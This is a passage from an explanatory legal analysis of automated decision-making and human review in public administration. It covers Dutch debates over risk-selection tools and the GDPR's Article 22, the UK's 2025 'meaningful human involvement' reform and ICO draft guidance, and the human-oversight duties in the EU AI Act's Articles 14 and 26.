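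On the second route, the authority worries mainly about repeated selection. If the benefits agency picked 500 of its 10,000 claims at random every year, a claimant would face a check about once in twenty years. If the model gives points for having been selected before, the same people may face one every year. In a later letter, the authority cites a 2023 case at the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, in which software had selected a woman's tax return because the tax administration had corrected an earlier one and because she deducted high care costs relative to her income. Rules like these can select chronically ill people on low incomes year after year, and at some point that becomes a significant effect.

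### The list that the cabinet did not make

The cabinet replied on 3 December 2024 in *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (Ministeries van Binnenlandse Zaken, Justitie en Veiligheid en Financiën, 2024). It concluded that no legal bases were missing, because agencies may select people without additional legislation if any consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. It would re-examine Article 40 but thought it could stay.

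The cabinet also dropped the inventory that MPs had asked for. It argued that a government-wide list no longer seemed necessary because, according to the authority, the tools did not fall under Article 22. It also argued that a separate inventory would burden the people already entering algorithms in the public Algorithm Register. Instead, a network of public service providers would analyse several selection tools in practice.

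The workload argument is fair, but the legal argument does not support the conclusion. The authority had described when a tool falls outside Article 22, but had expressly stated that it had not investigated whether anything unlawful was happening. Whether a given tool meets the conditions is a question of fact, and an inventory was the obvious way to answer it. The cabinet nevertheless wrote that prohibited automated decisions did not occur in the vast majority of cases within government.

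In a committee debate on 28 January 2025, the DENK MP Ergin asked whether the authority was reading the GDPR less strictly than the Court of Justice had in SCHUFA. The state secretary for legal protection, Struycken, answered on 6 March that he saw no sign of this (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens*, 2025). Under SCHUFA, a decision that a person formally takes can still count as automated if it depends mainly on a score, and the authority's demand for meaningful intervention is based on the same idea.

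This answer covers the tax assessment that follows a check, but not the check itself. A score may have little influence on the assessment and still fully determine who gets checked, which was the state advocate's concern.

#### The motions of February 2025

MPs returned to the subject in a debate on 20 February 2025 and tabled four motions (Tweede Kamer, *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*).

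| Motion | Request | Government's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Six Dijkstra (NSC) | A plan from each ministry for registering algorithms with a high impact, and a progress report covering the authority's conditions | Left to the House |
| Kathmann (GroenLinks-PvdA) and Six Dijkstra | Always tell people when automated risk selection has led to a decision, and how to object | Left to the House |
| Ergin (DENK) | A list of all algorithms whose selections have consequences without meaningful human intervention | Against |
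| Ergin (DENK) | A study of whether companies follow the government's guide to non-discriminatory design | Against |

Ergin had narrowed his request for a list to fit the cabinet's new position. He now asked only for tools that failed the authority's third condition, rather than everything that might be illegal. If the cabinet was right, the list would be short. Szabó, the state secretary for digitalisation, replied that filling the Algorithm Register already met the request. Ergin objected that the register contained only 4% of algorithms.

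The House scheduled the votes for 4 March. The government later worked on the first two motions, which suggests that they passed. The government did not give Ergin a list. When the Socialist MP Van Nispen asked again that spring, Van Marum and Struycken (2025), in *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)*, again refused to publish one. They added that, as far as they knew, agencies used risk selection only to assess whether action was needed, and that consequences followed after meaningful human intervention. They wrote this on 1 July, five weeks before the authority reported otherwise about the country's most prominent user of such tools.

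### For and against the authority's reading

Van Nispen's questions were about Çapkurt's article, which had appeared in April. Çapkurt first argues that the five conditions do not fit Article 22, which has its own three tests, for the decision, its automation and its effects. Checking for discrimination and informing people are duties under the GDPR, but whether an agency fulfils them does not determine whether it has made an automated decision.

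Van Marum and Struycken found this understandable and replied that the authority had written the conditions for selection that falls outside Article 22, so they need not match the article's tests. That defence is reasonable, but it makes the advice harder to use, because only the third and fourth of the five conditions decide whether the article applies. An agency that fails to inform people, for example, breaks the law but does not thereby need a statute for its selection.

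Çapkurt also objects to the authority's emphasis on what the official knows about the algorithm. Article 22 is meant to prevent a single factor, the score, from deciding whether someone gets a home visit, and it does not regulate the official's knowledge. A caseworker who reads every payslip has made up her own mind even if she does not know the selection rule. But what she knows about the algorithm is good evidence of whether she could make up her own mind, particularly if the file contains little beyond what the model has already used.

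The most important disagreement is about the check itself. The authority considers a check foreseeable and therefore normally insignificant. Çapkurt accepts that everyone who applies for money must expect the agency to check the facts, but thinks that a profile alone should not determine whom it investigates. If a profile alone does determine this, the choice to investigate is probably a solely automated decision.

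The authority's position makes some practical sense. An agency could send the same request for payslips to a random claimant, and few people would say it significantly affected her. Requiring a statute for every such request would also make the statute a formality. The case is weaker for heavier checks and for people whom the software selects repeatedly, but the authority makes exceptions for both. Its reading of Article 22 seems the better one, although the Court of Justice has not ruled on selection by public bodies, and the court's broad view of "decision" in SCHUFA could support the stricter reading.

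Çapkurt compares two systems to show how much depends on the facts. In 2023 Amsterdam tested an algorithm called Slimme Check ("smart check") on 1,582 applications for social assistance, and it flagged 408. Staff went through a checklist of six questions before deciding whether a flagged application should go to an enforcement specialist, so Article 22 probably did not apply. The city dropped the algorithm because it could not rule out bias, although the algorithm selected better than the manual process.

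The model behind the childcare benefits affair is harder to classify. The benefits office reused its scores in joint projects with other public bodies, to which it submitted 561 suspicious addresses for investigation. The score was the only reason for submitting 56 of them. For most other uses, nobody can reconstruct what the scores led to because the records are missing. Çapkurt therefore calls it extremely strange that the cabinet used the advice to refuse an inventory. Nobody can declare in general that Article 22 does not apply without knowing how a score influences officials.

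#### Private life needs a law as well

Çapkurt also argues, independently of Article 22, that collecting and analysing personal data for profiling easily interferes with private life. Article 8 of the ECHR allows such interference only under a law, which must be more precise the more serious the interference is, and the Dutch Constitution requires an act of parliament. Çapkurt therefore considers the authority's phrase "without specific legislation" too hasty.

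The Dutch courts have applied this test to selection before. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled on a case in which tax inspectors compared police number-plate images with drivers' mileage records to choose whom to investigate. It found that no law provided a sufficiently precise basis for gathering a year of drivers' movements across the country. For less intrusive selection, a general power can be enough. The Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest court for social security, accepted in 2015 that municipalities may use risk profiles under their general power to investigate social assistance claims. In 2020 it added that they must be able to explain why they checked someone. Eindhoven could not explain this, so the court could not test its profile.

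Van Marum and Struycken agreed that interference with private life needs a clear and foreseeable law. They thought the law assigning an agency its public task also provides the basis for processing the data. After the 2017 judgment, such a law cannot provide that basis for every tool. It probably does for a rule that compares a return with the employer's own figures, but this is much more doubtful for a model that combines dozens of data sources.

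A claimant may also gain more from this argument than from Article 22. Courts normally exclude evidence that an authority obtained by breaching a fundamental right, but they do not always exclude it after a breach of the GDPR. And a judge can assess the law behind a profile without first finding out what the official did with the score.

### Telling people about the selection

The Awb could make selection visible to people whether or not it is a significant decision under Article 22. The Senate has a file on the subject, "Grip on algorithmic decision-making by government", and in a Senate debate on 21 March 2023 a state secretary promised to look at strengthening the act. The government published a discussion paper for consultation in 2024 and received sixteen responses. Van Marum (2025) analysed them for both chambers in *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid* on 11 July 2025.

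Most respondents wanted more transparency. A group of academics around public law professor Meuwese proposed adding a sentence to Article 3:46 of the Awb, which requires sound reasons for every decision. The new sentence would require authorities that used an algorithm to explain in plain language which data they used and which rules they applied. The same group suggested a public register of decision rules, and a private individual wanted agencies to be required to list every algorithm they use for decisions in the existing register. The Council for the Judiciary wondered whether a specialised investigating judge could help courts with cases involving algorithms. The association of municipalities asked for clear limits instead of open norms that agencies and courts would have to define later.

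Van Marum agreed that the government should do more and promised to work on possible changes to the Awb and on what people need to know and how agencies can tell them. He recognised that a fully automated decision might need a different explanation from an algorithm that handles one step, such as selecting people for a check. But he did not announce a bill. The government had consulted in 2024 on a separate draft act that would strengthen the safeguards in the Awb and change the duty to give reasons, but he kept the proposals on algorithms out of it.

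The academics' sentence would also leave a gap for selection. It is tied to a formal decision, so if an agency checks someone and takes no further action, she may never learn of the profile, even if the agency selects her again the following year.

### The tax administration has to show its work

The authority had meanwhile begun the kind of inventory that the cabinet refused, but only for the tax administration. On 6 March 2025, the day of the reply to Ergin, it asked the administration for information about its selection tools. On 8 August it sent its findings with an urgent request for a plan.

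In nearly 15% of the tax administration's more than 100 selection tools, no human intervened after the software made its selection, and in a few cases the administration did not know whether anyone did. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens noted that this is not automatically unlawful, since some selections have no significant effect. Weak grounds for selecting people were more widespread. In 40% of the tools, the criteria came from "general experience", and in almost 15% nobody had recorded where they came from. Fewer than 10% rested on statistical analysis. More than 20% used protected characteristics such as age, sex or nationality, which can be relevant to tax, but staff had tested only a very small number for bias.

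The authority does not accept experience as a justification. Each criterion needs its own recorded reason, based on the law or on validated research, and the tax administration must be able to show that a tool finds more violations than a random sample would. At the benefits agency, 30% of the 500 selected claims contain an error. If only 3 of the 50 random files contain one, the model clearly helps. If 12 do, the difference could be due to chance, and the agency would struggle to justify treating the selected claimants differently.

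The plan also had to answer whether specific legislation was necessary after all. Eight months earlier, the cabinet had concluded that no legal basis was missing. The finance ministry shared the request with the House in *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2025), and the tax administration (Belastingdienst) delivered its plan on time, on 1 December. It aimed to bring its tools into line with the legal and ethical requirements. The authority assessed the plan in *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026), dated 23 February. It called the plan a positive development in *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*, but raised points about the schedule and about keeping the list of tools complete.

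An agency can hardly find out whether a rule over-selects an ethnic group without data on ethnicity, which the GDPR normally forbids it to process. In September 2026 the authority told the finance ministry that the tax administration may, in exceptional cases, use such sensitive data to test for discrimination (Monterie, 2026, *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole*).

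On 11 November 2026, the government sent the House the authority's overall verdict on the period from 2024 to mid-2026. The letter is published in 1848.nl's *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026). The tax administration fell short on ten of the twelve points the authority examined, according to Metro's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026). It could not show that human intervention was meaningful, and it did too little to prevent discrimination in its selection criteria.

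Those are the first three of the five conditions on which the authority lets agencies select people without a statute. Officials may well be assessing many of the files properly, but the GDPR requires the organisation to prove it. If the tax administration cannot do so for a tool whose selections have significant effects, it has to change the process, stop using the tool or ask parliament for a law, which would have to meet the standard that SyRI failed. It is looking for improvements it can make sooner, but a spokesperson expected that getting data protection in order everywhere would take several more years.

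## How did the UK Parliament define meaningful human involvement?

In 2025 the UK Parliament made "meaningful human involvement" a legal test but did not define "meaningful". Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if nobody was meaningfully involved in taking it. Members of the House of Lords tried several times to add a definition, but the government refused and left the details to the data protection regulator and ministers. The same law removed most of the old prohibition on solely automated decisions. An organisation that fails the test must now usually give people certain safeguards, whereas under Article 22 of the EU's GDPR it might be barred from automating the decision at all.

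### What Parliament wrote

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, as the "UK GDPR". In section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, Parliament replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The whole section has been in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, notes that the new rules do not apply to earlier decisions.

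Article 22A contains the test and requires anyone applying it to consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the decision. It sets no threshold for this factor. If the benefits agency's caseworker reads the model's score and little else, her decision rests mostly on the profile, and her involvement looks weak even though she clicked the button. Her involvement looks much stronger if she reads payslips that the model never saw.

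Article 22B contains what remains of the prohibition. An organisation may not leave a significant decision to a computer if the decision uses sensitive data, which the law calls special category data. The exceptions are decisions made with explicit consent, and decisions that serve a substantial public interest and that a contract requires or a law requires or authorises. A narrower ban covers organisations that rely on a "recognised legitimate interest", a purpose the law approves in advance, for which they need not weigh the effect on people.

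All other significant decisions may be solely automated if the organisation has an ordinary legal basis for using the data. The line between these decisions and those under Article 22B is a little arbitrary. Nationality is not special category data, so using it as a risk indicator, as the model in the Dutch childcare benefits affair did, would not by itself bring a decision under Article 22B.

Article 22C lists four safeguards for every significant decision that is solely automated. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22C also covers decisions that a statute authorises, and in that respect it is broader than the EU's Article 22(3).

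Under Article 22D, the Secretary of State (the responsible minister) may declare by regulation that in certain cases there "is, or is not, to be taken to be" meaningful human involvement. Both Houses must approve such regulations, and they may not amend Article 22C when they add detail to the safeguards. But a minister could take a decision outside Article 22C without amending it by declaring that a caseworker's confirming click was meaningful, because the decision would then no longer be solely automated. The regulator's draft explanation of the test, published nearly eight weeks after the section took full effect, mentions no such regulations, so ministers had probably not used the power by then.

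Section 80 also changed the rules for the police and the intelligence services. The police may withhold the four safeguards, for instance to protect an investigation, if they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable and with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Under that test, a decision by the caseworker who has thirty seconds to confirm a cut would not count as entirely automated, because she could have rejected the cut. The general test is stricter because it requires the human involvement to be meaningful.

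### Who should say what "meaningful" means?

The government presented the reform partly as a way to prevent token reviews. At the bill's second reading in November 2024, it told the Lords that Article 22 was unclear, so organisations did not know when they could automate decisions, and that this led to "hollow attempts at token human involvement" (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*). Under the bill, involvement that was not meaningful would not count as human involvement.

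Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, wanted the bill to define meaningful human involvement. His Amendment 110 required a reviewer who had the "necessary competence" and training, could analyse the data and had the power to change the decision. The Lords debated it on 16 December 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Grand Committee*, 2024) in a Grand Committee, where an amendment passes only if nobody objects. Lord Clement-Jones reminded the minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, that she had tabled the same amendment to the previous government's data bill when Labour was in opposition.

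Viscount Colville, an independent peer, said that a nominal reviewer may lack competence or time, defer to the machine, or be unable to understand a black-box model. He cited the Amsterdam judgment against Uber, in which the court had called a human sign-off symbolic, and feared that a minister could declare that kind of sign-off sufficient. But Amendment 110 did not mention time, which an understaffed agency would probably cut first.

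Baroness Jones replied that the bill already ruled out tick-box reviews. She thought people should judge involvement "case by case", with the help of guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. She agreed that a person who reconsiders an automated decision should be competent and able to correct it, but saw no need to put qualifications into law. She said ministers needed the power to make regulations to respond quickly to new technology, and that they would have to consult the ICO first.

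Lord Knight, from her own party, asked how an organisation was supposed to judge this case by case, when it could only hope it had judged correctly and might face action later if it had not. His complaint was fair, but Amendment 110 would have solved only part of the problem, because an organisation would still have had to judge what competence was "necessary". The amendment's main advantage was that it would have put the criteria in the Act, so a regulator could not drop them when revising its guidance.

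The minister's position on the regulations was also hard to follow. She first said Clement-Jones's request for guidance on the term was unnecessary because ministers could use their power to describe what is and is not meaningful, but then said that the Secretary of State does not define the term. Clement-Jones called this "slightly splitting hairs".

Viscount Camrose, a Conservative former minister, tried to delete the ministerial power, although it came from a bill his own government had introduced. He preferred that the Secretary of State issue guidance and leave the decisions to organisations, or to the courts in a dispute. Labour had also changed its position, asking for a definition in opposition and refusing one in government. Governments of both parties seem to find an open definition more convenient.

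#### Solely or predominantly

Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and others also wanted the safeguards to cover "predominantly" automated decisions. Kidron wanted to stop organisations from escaping their duties by adding a trivial human step. According to Clement-Jones, the ICO had recommended a more radical change in 2021. Baroness Jones replied that predominantly automated decisions already include meaningful human involvement, so they need no further safeguards. Camrose also preferred a rule with only two categories.

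If courts apply "meaningful" strictly, Kidron's reviewer, whose involvement is trivial, already fails the test, and the amendment adds nothing. It would matter for a careful reviewer who works from a strong recommendation. Suppose a caseworker spends twenty minutes on each file and follows the model in 480 of 500 cases. Her involvement may well be meaningful, in which case the Act gives a claimant none of the four safeguards, even though the model probably influenced the outcome more than she did.

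Clement-Jones raised the subject again on 21 January 2025 at the report stage, when the whole House considers amendments (Parallel Parliament's *Report (1st Day) (Continued)* (2025)). Besides the word "predominantly", he proposed requiring the Secretary of State, together with the ICO, to produce a definition within six months of the Act's passing or explain why none was needed (UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*). By then the government had promised a code of practice, which he was willing to accept as long as the Secretary of State could not decide alone what "meaningful" meant.

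Article 22A became law without a definition of meaningful human involvement and without the word "predominantly". Article 22D gives the Secretary of State the power to set out in regulations what counts as meaningful human involvement. The peers' main gain was the code of practice, which the ICO now has a statutory duty to write, according to *AI and recruitment* by the law firm Edwin Coe.

### A bill about decisions that a person does take

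A definition of meaningful involvement does little for someone whom a model selects for investigation if an official then makes the actual decision. Clement-Jones tried to cover such people with his own bill, introduced in September 2024. Under Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* (2024), public authorities would have had to assess an algorithm's impact before using it and publish a record of it. They would also have had to give notice on a public register when an algorithm took a decision "wholly or partly", give the people affected meaningful information, train their staff and monitor the results.

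At the second reading on 13 December 2024, Clement-Jones cited figures from the campaign group Big Brother Watch. According to the group, councils had secretly given fraud risk scores to about 540,000 benefit applicants. An algorithm at the Department for Work and Pensions had also wrongly flagged 200,000 housing benefit claimants for possible fraud and error, which led to thousands of unnecessary investigations every month. Article 22A may not cover selections like these, for reasons that Dutch lawyers have debated.

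Another Liberal Democrat, Baroness Hamwee, recalled that two Home Secretaries had assured her committee that a human would always be in the loop. The committee worried that the human might only click at the end of the process. She would rather have machines in the loop of human decision-making.

Baroness Jones expressed "reservations". The government already had the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which departments publish records of the tools they use. It had made the standard mandatory through policy rather than statute, so that the standard would be easier to test and change. Departments must promise a record before they receive money for a relevant tool. She thought data protection law covered much of the rest.

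That answer was weak because few records existed. Three days later, Colville told the Grand Committee that departments had published eight records, while the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had found at least 74 uses of automated decision-making. He also pointed out that Labour's spokeswoman in the House of Commons, Stephanie Peacock, had tabled an amendment in 2023 to put the standard into law. The government published 14 more records that December and another ten by early February.

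Baroness Freeman, who had been responsible for tools that help doctors and patients choose cancer treatments, read the December batch of records. According to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, she found that the record for a trial of an object detection system in Cambridgeshire gave only the supplier's own test result, an average precision of 43.5%. An official deciding how far to trust the system learns little from that figure. She also wanted authorities to publish how their systems perform in real use and whether they work equally well for different groups, which would help reviewers more than most of the training requirements in these debates.

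The Conservatives supported the bill's aims but objected to its breadth. "Algorithmic" can describe almost any procedure, and Camrose thought it impractical to reassess a system after every update when systems often change daily. Limiting the duty to significant changes, as he suggested, would have met that objection. The Lords passed the bill unamended on 7 February 2025, and Westminster Brief's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* lists no activity since its first reading in the Commons.

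### The regulator's criteria

The ICO published its draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. The chapter on the definition, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), contains much of what the government had kept out of the Act. For human involvement to be meaningful, a person should:

- review the decision at a point where this can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
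- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

This list is close to Amendment 110. It is guidance, however, so courts need not follow it, and a minister's regulations would override it.

The reviewer has to meet these criteria for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. The 50 random files that the benefits agency adds to its caseworkers' queue do not change the status of the other automatic payments. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement either. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

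Like Amendment 110, the list does not mention how much time a reviewer has. The ICO calls the list non-exhaustive, so a court could still consider time, but a manager who uses it as a checklist will not find that question there. The Dutch data protection authority's guidance does include it.

One of the ICO's examples also seems too generous. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning, which the ICO treats as meaningful involvement. In a similar example from the Dutch authority's guidance, the employee was late because of a visit to the dentist, which a reviewer could learn only from information the system lacked. The HR manager in the ICO's example may have such information, but the example doesn't require it.

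The draft is least clear about what a "decision" is. According to the ICO, a system takes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information. If it applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, the decision is the person's. The Dutch authority treats a tax assessment as an automated decision when software calculates it from the figures in a return, even though this involves no profiling. The ICO lists determining tax liabilities among decisions with legal effects, so it may not intend a different result. But an agency could cite the payment card example to argue that a crude debt-matching rule, like the one in Australia's Robodebt scheme, takes no decisions. The final text should rule out that argument, since simple rules can do as much harm as learned models.

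The ICO (2026) took comments on the draft until 29 May, and Edwin Coe expected the final version later in the year, before the code of practice. The regulator has reason to be specific, because its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO has also warned recruiters that they need more safeguards than they seem to have.

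### The benefits agency under both laws

Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO's description of the reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The table applies both versions of the law to the agency.

| Practice | Article 22 of the EU's GDPR | Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR |
|---|---|---|
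| The system pays 9,500 claims that nobody opens | Needs a statute that authorises automation | Needs no special statute; claimants get the four safeguards |
| A caseworker spends 20 minutes on each of the 500 selected claims | Does not cover the payment decision | Does not cover the payment decision |
| A caseworker confirms each proposed cut in 30 seconds | Solely automated; unlawful without such a statute | Solely automated on the ICO's criteria; lawful with the four safeguards |
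| The model cuts payments by itself | Unlawful without such a statute | Lawful with the four safeguards |
| The model decides claims using health data | Needs explicit consent, or a law that serves a substantial public interest | Much the same |

The right-hand column shows only what Articles 22A to 22D allow. The Equality Act and the general duties to process data fairly and accurately still apply, and benefits law may require evidence that a score cannot provide. On the second row, *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review by LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, adds that decisions outside the special rules will in many cases still be subject to human review and transparency duties under other law.

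The fourth row shows what claimants lose. Of the 500 claims that the model flags, 350 contain no error. An agency that reviews all 500 before cutting any payments spends about 167 hours and can catch most of the mistakes. An agency that cuts all 500 payments first and reviews only the complaints might hear from 100 of the 350 people, spend about 33 hours on reviews and restore their money. The other 250 would have the same rights but still lose their payments. Under the EU's rule, this agency would need a statute before making any cuts.

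People can still ask for human review after an automated decision, so Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, described the change too broadly when he said in Computing's *UK Data Use and Access Bill reduces safeguards say peers* that the bill was "rolling back the right to human review". Clement-Jones was more precise when he told the Lords that individuals would now have to enforce their rights, while companies would no longer have to show why automation was permissible.

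Business lawyers mostly welcomed the change. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* describes it as offering "new strategic opportunities". Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* is more cautious in tone, because people's rights largely continue and, on the ICO's reading, a general privacy notice is not enough. The organisation must tell people enough to understand the decision about them.

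The best argument for the reform is that it lets agencies be open about token human review. Under Article 22, an agency that admits its caseworkers only confirm the model's cuts may be admitting that it broke the law, so it has a strong reason to claim that the caseworkers make the decisions. Under the new articles, it can admit that they don't and offer the safeguards. Claimants would then at least learn that a computer had cut their payment and that they could ask for a person to intervene. But the agency still saves work by calling the review meaningful, because it then owes none of the four safeguards, and claimants can rarely find out how long anyone looked at their file.

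## What must a high-risk AI system let its human overseer do?

Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who develops a system for a listed high-risk purpose must build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. Because the Act classifies systems by their purpose, this duty applies even if a person already makes every decision. By contrast, the special rules on automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR and its British successor do not apply if a person really takes the decision.

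Article 14 puts those requirements on the provider, who develops the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, such as the benefits agency, to assign competent people to oversee it. For uses like benefits, credit and recruitment, neither article applies until 2 December 2027. A draft European standard already turns much of Article 14 into technical requirements, but it is written for providers. The Polish employment service's reviews failed mainly because of how managers ran the offices.

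### Adding a reviewer does not change the classification

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk purposes in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. Point 5(a) covers AI systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) includes the example of a benefits agency that uses a system to analyse applications and flag possible errors or signs of fraud. A case handler then assesses whether each flagged claim is fraudulent. The Commission considers the system high-risk because the flag determines who faces further scrutiny, delay, suspension or possibly refusal.

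The Commission argues that human involvement, such as a case handler's, cannot change a system's purpose and therefore does not affect its classification. The law requires human oversight of systems that are already high-risk.

The Dutch data protection authority thinks that selecting people for a check usually affects them too little for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. Article 14 belongs to a different law, the AI Act, so a Dutch agency might need no special statute to select claims with a model and still have to use a model that meets that article.

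A provider can exempt a listed system under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The person's role counts only as evidence of how small the system's task is. In the draft guidelines, a chatbot that tells a case handler the applicant's age is exempt if the handler has to review the information. A chatbot that answers the handler's legal questions about a specific application is high-risk, even though the handler remains responsible for the decision. The agency's model cannot use the exemption because it profiles people. Splitting it into modules would not make it exempt, since the Commission treats parts that jointly influence a decision as one system.

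The Commission leaves tax remission out of point 5(a) because it is not a benefit or service as such. Many of the tools that select Dutch income tax returns are therefore probably not covered, although a machine-learning model for childcare benefits probably would be. Rules written by people do not count as AI under the Act, so a crude debt-matching rule can do great harm without any duty under Article 14.

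The European Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, there is no formal timetable for adopting it, and even the final version will not be binding.

### What the provider has to build

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the article, which the 2026 amendments did not change. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Tests before launch do not replace this oversight. The standard is demanding, but the Act includes no measure of it, such as a share of errors that overseers should catch.

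Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. The paragraph also covers misuse that the provider can reasonably foresee. For example, a hurried caseworker might treat a high score as a reason for a larger cut. To guard against this, the provider could show the reason for the flag but not the score.

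Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system "when technically feasible" (such as an override button), identify measures for the deployer to carry out (such as requiring two officials to approve every cut), or do both.

This choice determines who pays for oversight. Building a two-stage screen costs the provider money, while adding a sentence to the manual costs it almost nothing and leaves the agency to provide the staff. The words "when technically feasible" suggest that building comes first, but paragraph 3 does not clearly require a provider to try building the measure in before relying on instructions. An agency that develops its own model is both provider and deployer, so it pays either way.

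### Five abilities

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The list starts with understanding the system's capacities and limitations and monitoring it well enough to detect anomalies. At the benefits agency, a caseworker should know that 70 of every 100 flagged claims contain no error. Anomalies are harder for her to spot, because if an employer's payroll software reported March twice for 40 people, their files might be spread across four caseworkers over two weeks. Somebody needs a screen that shows flags by employer, which the provider has to supply or make possible.

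Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is the weakest requirement on the list, because people can know about the bias and still have it. When the Commission's researchers warned recruiters and bankers that a model might lead them to discriminate, the warning made little difference to how closely they followed the model. A provider could probably argue that a training slide and an on-screen reminder are enough to meet the requirement.

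The system must also let the overseer interpret its output correctly. A non-binding guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), suggests counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the result to be different. For example, the explanation could be that a claimant would not have been flagged if the tax record had matched the payslips, so the caseworker would know to check those records.

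The fourth ability is to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Spanish police officers could raise the risk score that the VioGén system gave a violent partner, but not lower it. If such a system counts as high-risk AI, a one-way override seems unlikely to satisfy this broad wording.

Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state for an administrative system. A robot arm is probably safe when it stops moving, but halting a benefits system also stops payments to claimants.

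### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14(5) adds a requirement for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The rule addresses cases like the one in Detroit, where police arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. But it does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police and border guards are the most likely users of the technology, so national parliaments can largely decide how much the rule matters.

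Requiring two reviewers also provides less protection than it appears to if both look at the same blurred image after the software has told them it is a match. The word "separately" clearly rules out a joint signature, but it is less clear whether the second reviewer may know the first one's answer. The EDPS describes two arrangements for second reviewers, one of which would prevent this.

### What the deployer has to organise

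The central oversight duty in the European Commission's *Article 26* is that deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The EU data protection regulators already asked for authority and competence in WP251, so *Article 26* adds training and support. It doesn't mention time, and neither did the British peers' amendment or the ICO's draft criteria, although a court could well treat enough time as part of "support".

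Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and activities when implementing the oversight measures the provider has indicated. An agency can therefore choose how to carry out those measures but cannot skip them, and it would be stretching the text to cite this freedom in defence of thirty-second reviews. Article 26(1) also requires the agency to use the system according to its instructions. If the provider's instructions require a caseworker to read the payslips before she sees the model's reason, an agency that skips this step breaks the law, even though the Act doesn't mention payslips.

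Some other duties in Article 26 affect oversight less directly:

- The agency must monitor the system, and if using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.
- It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. A claimant who learns of an error a year later may find that the record of the review has gone. Finnish authorities, by comparison, must be able to show for at least five years at which stages a person took part.
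- As a public authority, it may not use a system that is missing from the EU's database of high-risk systems.
- It must tell people that they are subject to the system if it makes decisions about them or helps to make them.

The last duty covers more people than the notices Dutch MPs asked for in 2025, which were limited to cases where risk selection had led to a decision. The agency's model scores all 10,000 claims, so on a natural reading the agency should inform all 10,000 claimants, including the 9,500 whose claims nobody opens. They would learn only that the agency uses the system, not how it scored them.

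The 2026 amendments weakened a related duty in Article 4. Organisations must still take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff, but they need not guarantee any specific level. Article 26(2) still separately requires overseers of high-risk systems to have competence and training, and Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows the same wording in the amended Act.

*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022), a paper on public service organisations, criticised the Commission's original proposal for putting little emphasis on what overseers are responsible for. Article 26(2) partly addresses this criticism by requiring capable overseers, but it still does not describe what they should do with a file.

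### When the duties begin

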